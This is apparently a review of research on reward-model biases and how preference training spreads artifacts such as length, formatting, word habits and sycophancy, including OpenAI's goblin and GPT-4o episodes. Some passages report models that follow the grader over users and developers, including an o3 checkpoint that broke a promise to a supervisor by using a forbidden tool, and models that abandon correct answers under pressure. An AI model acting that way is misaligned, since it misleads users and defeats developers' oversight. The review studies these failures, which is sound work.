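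### Simple and entangled biases

Fein and colleagues divide the biases they found into simple and entangled ones. A reward model turns a response into a long list of internal numbers before scoring it. A bias is simple if a single weighted combination of those numbers, called a direction, captures most of it, and entangled if it is mixed up with information the reward model needs. They class length, hedging and answer order as simple, and agreement with users and sensitivity to a model's style as entangled. Much of their evidence comes from how well they could reduce each bias by deleting its direction.

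As a separate check, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise each bias from the reward model's activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For length, the first classifier's AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00, and the second's was between 0.51 and 0.77. Most of the information about length was therefore in one direction, though the smallest Skywork model still had much of it in other directions.

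For most of the reward models, the classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing agreement with a user's wrong answer from agreement with a correct one. This supports calling the agreement bias entangled, because a repair can't remove the harmful kind of agreement if the reward model represents both kinds in much the same way. The evidence that style bias is entangled is weaker. Its AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is not very different from the result for answer order, a bias the researchers call simple. Simple and entangled biases are probably better thought of as ends of a scale.

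### Taking a pair out of the training data

A counterfactual pair changes the response and keeps the reward model fixed. Verhoeven and colleagues did the reverse. They measured counterfactual memorisation, which *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines as the difference that training on an example makes to a model's performance on that same example. For a preference pair, this is

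memorisation = E[ P(chosen beats rejected) | pair in training ] − E[ P(chosen beats rejected) | pair not in training ]

where P is the probability from the Bradley-Terry model and E means the average over many trained reward models. If reward models give the rater's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair but only 0.4 otherwise, memorisation is 0.5. A pair at 0.9 in both cases has zero memorisation because general rules are enough to predict it. A pair at 0.2 in both cases also has zero, but because the models never learned it. The researchers therefore report the two averages separately as well.

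The researchers trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. This avoided the tens of thousands of runs needed to retrain without each pair in turn. They held out whole users rather than single pairs because a reward model could otherwise learn a person's tastes from that person's other choices.

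They then described the responses with 84 features, such as length, emotion and politeness, and added what the datasets record about the users and chatbots. A small neural network used the differences between the two responses in each pair to predict how reward models would handle it. For pairs outside the training data, the network explained 52% of the variation in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment.

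In PRISM, chatbot identity affected these predictions most. The reward models ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as the raters did. When a response from an unpopular chatbot won, the models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models recognised each chatbot's style and used it to predict the winner.

That may be right, but a reward model that judged quality fairly well would behave similarly. Better chatbots usually write better answers, so a win for a weak one is unexpected whether or not the reward model recognises its style. The strength of the result also depends on how it is measured. Chatbot identity alone explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, while the strength of the rater's preference for the winner explained 21%.

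Authorship did not vary in Community Alignment. The researchers attribute the poor results on less-educated users' unseen choices to memorisation of a trait tied to the second recruitment wave. That wave supplied roughly nine in ten of the less-educated users.

Inconsistent choices by second-wave users may explain the poor results on held-out users better than a shared pattern does. Each subset left out a fifth of the users, so most of the second wave was still in the training data. If its members had shared a pattern that the reward models could learn, training on some of them should have helped the models predict the others' choices. The models would have had to memorise inconsistent choices one at a time, perhaps because some users rated carelessly. Comparing how often users in each wave agreed on the same prompt would help to decide between the two explanations.

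The reward models also memorised pairs in which the rater had strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a waste of capacity, since such pairs should be easy to predict from general rules. In PRISM, training pushed the scores further apart when the preference was stronger, which explains some of the pattern. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where training did not use preference strength.

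On pairs outside the training data, the reward models relied heavily on length and on whether a response complied with the request. They tended to be right when the preferred response was longer or more complex. A rule such as "longer is better" fails on many of the pairs they had to memorise, in which the rater preferred a refusal or a very short response, sometimes a single word.

These reward models had only 1 billion parameters each, and training adjusted about 2% of those. The researchers trained them for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy had peaked after one. Final accuracy was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes probably increased memorisation, and adjusting so few parameters probably reduced it. The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer runs. The larger model memorised slightly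 more, but its results for individual pairs correlated strongly with the smaller model's, and the same groups of features mattered. The researchers make no claim about models above 10 billion parameters.

### Edited responses and natural ones

Editing responses gives the best evidence that a feature affects a reward model's score when the edit is mechanical, as when Fein and colleagues added a hedging phrase to otherwise identical answers. But researchers must choose each feature in advance. Regression on unedited pairs of responses can cover dozens of features at once, including ones that are hard to edit, such as authorship and recruitment, but it shows only correlations.

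All three studies found that length affects scores in ways that neither correctness nor people's choices justify, but the direction of the effect differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models gave longer answers higher scores, and so did Verhoeven and colleagues. Fein and colleagues tested newer models, which gave longer answers lower scores on maths problems. The training data and the questions both differed between the studies, so either could explain the reversal. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a new reward model will score longer answers higher, and a fixed penalty on length would make some reward models worse.

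The evidence on flattery is more mixed. Verhoeven and colleagues found that features such as validating the user's feelings were poor predictors of how reward models would handle a pair of responses. This is consistent with the modest preference for a flattering tone that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. Neither study varied whether the user was right, so neither rules out the larger effect of a user's mistaken answer.

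The three studies of authorship, by Fein, Verhoeven and Zhu and their colleagues, reach similar conclusions, but all of them use responses as the chatbots wrote them. Researchers could test the effect more convincingly by having several chatbots restate the same answer in their own words, checking that the facts and length had not changed, and comparing the scores. If the versions in one chatbot's style still consistently scored highest, quality would no longer be a good explanation.

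## Training experiments that control the data

A reward model's bias can come from its preference data, the language model it was built on, or both. To separate these causes, researchers train models on datasets that differ only in a deliberately added artifact, or only in which model wrote the responses.

### A few hundred biased pairs

Very little biased data is enough to give a reward model a strong preference for bold text or lists. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several responses to each prompt, and deleted every example with the formatting they wanted to study. They then took other responses with bold text or lists, made a copy of each without that formatting, and marked the formatted version as chosen. Both versions had the same content, so the label could only reflect the formatting.

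They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting, so a model with no formatting preference would score 50%.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chose the bold version | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

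The original data had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. The slight preference for bold text that appeared without any biased pairs may come from the underlying language model, a chatbot that already used a lot of bold text. But 200 test pairs are too few to rule out chance.

Such a small number of pairs can do this because the formatted version always won. In the straight-line approximation, an artifact that doesn't overlap with quality gets a weight proportional to m_z / V_z, its mean difference divided by its mean square. If one pair in a thousand has a difference of 1 and the rest have none, both averages are 0.001 and the ratio is 1. If one pair in ten does, both averages are 0.1 and the ratio is still 1. A rare artifact would therefore eventually reach the same weight as a common one, but more slowly, because fewer pairs push in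 that direction.

Most real preference data are less one-sided. In the collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, lists won 65.5% of the time, and the two responses also differed in content. The experiment therefore shows how little data it takes to teach a model a perfectly consistent bias, but it doesn't show how much weight a model learns to give formatting from ordinary data. Perfectly consistent biases still occur in practice, for example when developers label pairs by a fixed rule.

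Zhang and colleagues also gave the formatting test to existing models. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time and the emoji version 87% of the time. ArmoRM, which labelled most of the collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, chose bold text 98% of the time but chose lists only 50.5% of the time. ArmoRM may therefore have favoured responses with lists in that collection because of other features that came with the lists rather than the layout.

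Chatbots trained against the biased reward models adopted the formatting. In the first experiment, a Llama 3 chatbot wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the chatbot on those pairs. The chatbot already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training with any of the four reward models, including the one trained on no biased pairs. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's data increased the bold text in the chatbot's answers.

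The second experiment started from a chatbot that used less formatting and compared this offline procedure with online training, in which the chatbot writes new responses after each round and the reward model scores them. After one round of 20,000 prompts, the chatbot trained online used about as much formatting as the one trained offline did after 60,000. After further rounds, the chatbot trained online used considerably more.

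This may be because the researchers updated the reference model after each round. The penalty for drifting from that model limits how far one round can raise an artifact's odds, but after an update the same increase could happen again. If each round doubles the odds, a chatbot that uses lists in 20% of its answers would use them in 33% after one round and 67% after three. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also produced more formatting than offline DPO, but its drift penalty started at a tenth of the strength of DPO's, which could explain some of the difference.

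Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n sampling exploits the same biases. If 20% of a chatbot's responses contain a list and the reward model always ranks those first, the top-ranked of eight responses will contain a list 83% of the time.

### Accuracy with artifacts in the training data

Some training methods might resist artifacts better than others. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce only good responses. DPO uses pairs of responses, one preferred over the other. KTO, a relative of DPO, uses responses individually labelled as good or bad.

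The researchers built nine datasets covering maths problems, questions about a document, and instructions with strict constraints. They put an artifact in either 10% or 90% of the examples and trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters with each method, producing 162 models. Some artifacts were irrelevant additions to the correct response, such as a date. Others restricted the data to a narrow range. In one set of maths problems, extra steps such as "divide it by 20.0" kept every correct answer between 1 and 5.

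On maths, DPO and KTO were more accurate than supervised fine-tuning at both levels, and raising the share of artifacts to 90% usually made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning was more accurate on most of the document questions, at roughly 40% to 48% against 30% to 34%. Accuracy on two of the three instruction tasks was too low for a useful comparison.

Shuieh and colleagues suspect that comparison-based methods give too much weight to any pattern that separates good responses from bad ones. The results on document questions fit this explanation. A model trained only on good answers may copy the dates in them, but DPO also contrasts them with bad answers that have no dates, which makes the date look like the reason an answer is good. On maths, wrong solutions may be informative enough to outweigh this effect.

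DPO's lead on maths is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because DPO was already ahead with 10% artifacts and may just teach maths better. On the problems with answers from 1 to 5, DPO's accuracy fell modestly with 90% artifacts, while supervised fine-tuning's sometimes rose.

Accuracy also fails to capture much of what a model learns from an artifact. In one maths dataset, correct solutions always contained words such as "number". A model that put "number" into every solution would still get full marks whenever its answer was correct, so accuracy can stay stable even when the artifact weight is large. Counting how often the trained models produced the added words or dates would measure that weight more directly.

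### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic examples

Anyone who inspects these datasets can see the added dates and bold text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a much less visible bias in the published training data of Olmo 3.

This 7-billion-parameter open model went through three stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The DPO data have three parts. In 125,000 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 examples are longer conversations.

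The researchers measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is how often the model then switched to a wrong answer. It was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. DPO on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate from 12.5% to 38.1% according to the paper's full table (its text gives 35%), and DPO on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised it to 21.1%.

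The DPO data contain no examples of a model giving way like this. Only 4% of the data are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of them. In those 11, the user mostly asks for facts that the model left out, and both responses comply.

A general preference for agreement doesn't explain the increase either. Judged by a language model, chosen responses agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. So Shapira and colleagues' account of sycophancy, in which the reward favours agreement and training amplifies it, doesn't seem to apply here.

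Blank and colleagues attribute the change to the models that wrote the responses, which they call teachers. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the scores that best explain the labels are

score(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to response y. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly the probability that C wrote the first of two responses and R the second. DPO thus trains the student toward whatever C does more than R, whether or not it improves the response. The large Qwen model changed correct answers in 13.6% of the tests and the small one in 0.6%, so by this reasoning the student should learn to change its answers more.

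To test this, the researchers kept the prompts, replaced the teachers, and trained a new student for each pair of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Reversing the labels of the original Qwen pairs lowered the student's sycophancy rate to 0.6%, but it also lowered the student's accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%.

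They repeated the test on Tülu 3, another open model. Its original DPO stage, which used pairs judged by GPT-4, had lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, the rate rose to 27.0%.

The choice of teachers almost certainly caused the change in these experiments. It is less clear which property of the teachers was responsible, because the larger teacher was usually also more sycophantic. Across the 16 pairs of single teachers in the paper's table, the ratio of the teachers' sizes predicts the student's rate about as well as the ratio of their sycophancy rates does, explaining roughly 80% of the variation. Pairs in which the smaller teacher was more sycophantic help separate the two explanations.

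| Teacher for chosen responses (its sycophancy rate) | Teacher for rejected responses (its sycophancy rate) | Student's rate (12.5% before DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B (5.3%) | Qwen 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen 4B (6.7%) | Qwen 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The OLMo 2 results vary with the teachers' sycophancy. The Qwen results vary with the teachers' size, and by a wider margin, although the two Qwen teachers had nearly equal sycophancy rates. Sycophancy and size may both matter, or both may only correlate with some other cause. A cleaner test would use two copies of the same model, with one trained to be more sycophantic.

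The word "sycophancy" may also be too broad for what the student learned. When the user's objection named a particular wrong answer, Olmo 3 already adopted it 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. The small Qwen teacher gave way to such objections in 59% of the tests and the large one in 54%, so they differ greatly only when the user names no alternative. In the Tülu experiment, the student became more likely to change its answer after a general objection, but the rate at which it adopted a wrong answer named by the user fell from 71% to 60%. The students may have learned to treat an objection as a sign of a mistake rather than to agree with the user, though switching from a right answer to a wrong one is harmful in either case.

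### Why the rejected responses matter

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate only to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. If the student had only copied those responses, the two methods should have had the same effect. Blank and colleagues tried six other methods that use both good and bad responses, including KTO. All six produced rates of 32% or more, though after two of them the model often failed to give a readable answer.

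The comparison supports the idea that the student learns the difference between its teachers. The student trained only on the original Qwen pairs ended at nearly three times the rate of its more sycophantic teacher, which is hard to explain by copying. But supervised fine-tuning and DPO also differ in learning rate and in how much they change a model, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the effect comes from imitating a teacher and how much from learning the contrast between the two.

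The researchers next tried to find and remove the training examples responsible for the sycophancy. They measured how the model's activations on the test questions changed between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For each training pair, they took the difference between the model's activations on the chosen and rejected responses, then removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to that change. Earlier researchers had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000 pairs this way. Here, removing up to 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy.

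The size of the dataset explains much of this. Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, which nearly matches the rate from the full DPO stage. Removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs leaves 200,000, far more than are needed to produce the effect. A filter could therefore work only if the pairs it removed caused most of the effect.

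This rules out a small group of harmful examples that the method can recognise, but a group that it can't recognise could still exist. A second method gave a similar result. It scores each pair by how far an instruction to yield to social pressure moves a model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random ones, and with Olmo 3's own settings there was no difference. The second method can work, since it found influential pairs in an older dataset.

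The evidence therefore favours a weak signal spread over a large part of the data, but it is still unknown what the signal consists of. The student has to learn a habit that appears only when a user objects, from data in which almost no user objects. Larger and smaller Qwen models presumably differ in many small ways in their ordinary answers, and some of those differences must be linked, inside the student, to how it reacts to objections.

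### When the reward is always correct

A habit can also spread when the grader, the process that scores responses during training, makes no mistakes. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which the researchers set to be right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

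They then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the suggestion named that answer with how often it did so when the suggestion named a different wrong one. When suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion. The sums were probably difficult for a model with only half a billion parameters, so following the suggestion was an easier way to earn the reward. This is what the theory predicts for a useful artifact when quality is hard to judge.

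Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's frequency is then

change = Cov(ω, s)

where the covariance is the average of ω·s minus the product of the two averages. Suppose half of a model's responses follow the suggestion, and one training step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The average of ω·s is 0.55 and the product of the averages is 0.5, so the share that follows the suggestion rises by 0.05, to 55%.

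The reward doesn't appear in this equation. A trait spreads if training makes responses with that trait more likely, for whatever reason. Shapira and colleagues' result on sycophancy is the special case where ω is proportional to e^(k × score).

The equation follows from the definition of ω, so an experiment can't refute it. The researchers tested whether samples from a real model are enough to estimate it, and the estimates closely tracked the measured rise in suggestion-following. The equation requires the probabilities after each training step, so it is useful for monitoring a trait during training but not for forecasting which traits will spread.

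### What people want and what the grader rewards

Many of these results fit a general argument about rater errors. Suppose raters consistently overrate confident answers. A model trained to earn their approval does best if it learns this error along with their real preference, because they approve of the answer the error favors whenever the two conflict. A more capable model will learn this predictable error more precisely. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small group of raters usually stands in for all of a chatbot's users, so that group's peculiarities also become part of the training target. By this argument, good training gives a model a concept of what people want that includes the raters' mistakes.

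A model may learn an error in its training data without mistaking it for a human preference. A capable model has learned much about people from ordinary text, including that many readers dislike padding. It could represent what readers want separately from what graders reward, just as a student can know both the right answer and the answer an examiner expects. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect capable models to have separate concepts of the user, the developer and the grader, because each has a different role in the model's situation.

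If the reply is right, the model's concept of what people want may be free of the artifact. But its behaviour still depends on which concept guides its answers. A model that represents both what people want and what the grader rewards, and follows the grader, could be harder to correct than one that confuses the two, since further evidence about what people want would give it no new information. The grader's errors also create pressure to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that training pushes against the intended behaviour wherever the grader's judgement departs from the developers' intentions.

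They tested which of the two a model follows by giving it false beliefs about what each party wants. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards one way of writing code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure is

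grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of style f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

A gap of zero means the model favours neither party, and a positive gap means it follows the grader. The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because models that learned only one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others as well. In other versions of the test, the second party was OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

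To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the o3 versions followed the grader more as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

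The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

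The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it may already have been acting on that assumption. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

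These results support the first half of the reply. The late version could distinguish the grader's wishes from the leadership's and act on the grader's, sometimes stating the conflict in its written reasoning. But the first half is not very reassuring, because the model acted against what it had learned its developers wanted.

The test is weaker evidence about artifacts such as length and flattery. The model learned from the documents that the grader and the users disagreed, whereas a chatbot trained on human ratings would have to discover the raters' errors by itself. The documents also described an automatic grader of code, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders on programming tasks but rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat. Researchers could test the reply in the case of length by asking a chatbot that pads its answers whether readers would prefer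 the padded version or a shorter one. If it reliably picked the shorter one but kept padding, the two concepts would be separate. If it picked the padded one, the artifact would be part of its concept of what people want.

The result may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Olmo 3's readiness to drop correct answers had risen during DPO and hardly changed during reinforcement learning. The model seems to have learned that habit without learning to follow the grader, which suggests that the two can develop separately.

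### Why following the grader might spread

The difference between o3 and Olmo 3 could come from the amount or variety of reinforcement learning, the size of the model or something else. Several groups are trying to measure such causes instead of guessing at them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. They want to find which pressure makes an unwanted trait spread, so that developers can change that pressure instead of training against the trait itself.

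*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, more likely to emerge. If a fixed amount of training is spread over 100 kinds of task, a habit that earns reward on only one kind gets a hundredth of the reinforcement, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all of them. In the mathematical model, enough variety lets this strategy outcompete narrower habits even if it is very rare at the start, and the rarer it is, the more variety it needs.

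Varied data normally protect against artifacts, because a habit that earns high ratings in one dataset fails in another. Reddit's readers rewarded flippant jokes, for example, while the raters of HH-RLHF penalised them. But a model trained on both would gain less from a blanket rule about jokes than from working out whose ratings it was being trained on. Researchers could test whether varied data encourage this by training models with different numbers of graders who have conflicting habits, keeping the total amount of training fixed, and measuring the grader gap in each model.

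## Word habits and flattery traced in released chatbots

People outside a company can't retrain its chatbot with one reward removed, so they have to explain its habits from less direct evidence. Some comes from tests on open models and paid raters, and some from the developer's own records, one of the fullest of which is about goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, then the new model in ChatGPT, spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen each word a few times. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

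The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. This doesn't show that training was responsible, because the personality came with an instruction to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. OpenAI accepts that the instruction explains part of the effect.

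OpenAI compared responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some mentioning goblins or gremlins and some not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences in topic, but the responses are not counterfactual pairs that differ only in the word. A response with a goblin in it was probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Swapping "goblin" for a duller word and scoring the response again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score. The figure counts datasets, so it also doesn't show how large the advantage was in each. The Price equation implies that the habit could spread even if the word itself didn't raise the score,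 as long as training favored the responses that contained it.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but when OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that instruction. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. That seems likely, but a second cause acting on both settings would produce the same pattern, and only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule it out. Similar proportional increases can also add very different numbers of mentions. If mentions triple in both settings, and one setting started with 78 times as many as the other, it will account for nearly all of the new mentions in equal-sized samples of responses.

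Experiments on small open models make the transfer more believable. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Llama families to say "goblin" under one system prompt (the standing instruction a chatbot gets before the user's message), then counted how often they used the word under other prompts. They tested four habits, including this one, with 15 training prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while habits learned under some other prompts spread little.

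Zhao and colleagues could partly predict how far a habit would spread beyond its training prompt. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those under the default prompt. Habits trained under more distant prompts stayed more confined to those prompts, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. So a habit trained in one personality can leak into the others, but the amount varies widely. These models learned by copying examples full of goblins, whereas ChatGPT learned from a reward, so the amount of leakage may differ in ChatGPT.

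OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and other creatures fell. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI attributes the habit to a loop in which rewarded responses become fine-tuning examples, which strengthen the habit in the next round of training.

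OpenAI measured the increase and found the words in the data, but the link between them is an inference. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI identified the faulty reward, so the same reward could have taught the habit again. Training one copy without the creature examples and another without the reward would separate their effects. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it relied on an instruction never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

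### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to explain a more serious habit. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

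OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering response 0.4 lower than a plain one, while user ratings score it 1.0 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering response scores 0.12 lower overall. If the main reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering response scores 0.16 higher, so training now favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

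The evidence that this happened is weaker than the evidence about goblins. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test of the update without the user ratings. The same update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though not in general. User ratings could have been the main cause or one of several small ones. They aren't necessary for sycophancy to increase, since the Olmo 3 experiments increased it with pairs that contained no sycophantic examples.

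OpenAI is clearer about why it released the update. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users approved of the responses, and training on users' approval was the suspected cause.

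A better check would measure how flattery affects people. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of research on chatbot mannerisms, describe such a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants also preferred the validating chatbots and trusted them more. Some participants may have been right about their conflicts, but a higher rating doesn't mean the advice served the user better.

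Even a reward for tone alone might have made answers less accurate. Wu and colleagues also describe experiments in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

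### "Delve" and the people who rate chatbots

Unlike OpenAI, outside researchers who wanted to know why chatbots overused "delve" could not inspect the company's rewards. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, such as a new virus. They found 21 such words that GPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. In the abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

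They then looked for the source. The 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and human-written abstracts than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, so the chatbot was probably not just reproducing its training text. They also found no support for a popular theory that "delve" is common in the English of countries where companies hire raters, such as Nigeria. They checked this in a collection of texts from different varieties of English, though most of its national samples have only about a million words.

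Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama 2, one before and one after fine-tuning and human feedback. Abstracts by GPT-3.5 were more predictable than human ones to the later version, but slightly less predictable to the earlier version. This suggests that the word habits come from the later stages of training. However, predictability reflects everything about a text's style, and these 21 words are a small part of that.

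Finally, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Overall, the participants had no clear preference, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. By then the word was notorious as a sign of AI writing, so the participants may have recognized it as one, which the original raters could not have done. The study did not determine where the habit came from.

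The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), had a better design. It had two versions of Llama 3.2, again from before and after human feedback, continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The later version used many words much more often. "Underscore", for example, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words. The researchers then generated many variants of the same abstracts and paired variants that had many of these words with variants of similar length that had few.

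Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, most of them in Africa, to resemble the workers who rate chatbots. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, and Juzek and Ward conclude that human feedback is at least partly responsible for the overuse.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers' main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this and also gives 52.4%, but they report only that the figure differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Its standard error, calculated from the published figures, is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%, so the participants may have had no preference. The study also can't show whether the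 conclusion holds for "delve" itself, because the researchers removed every version containing any of the 21 best-known words.

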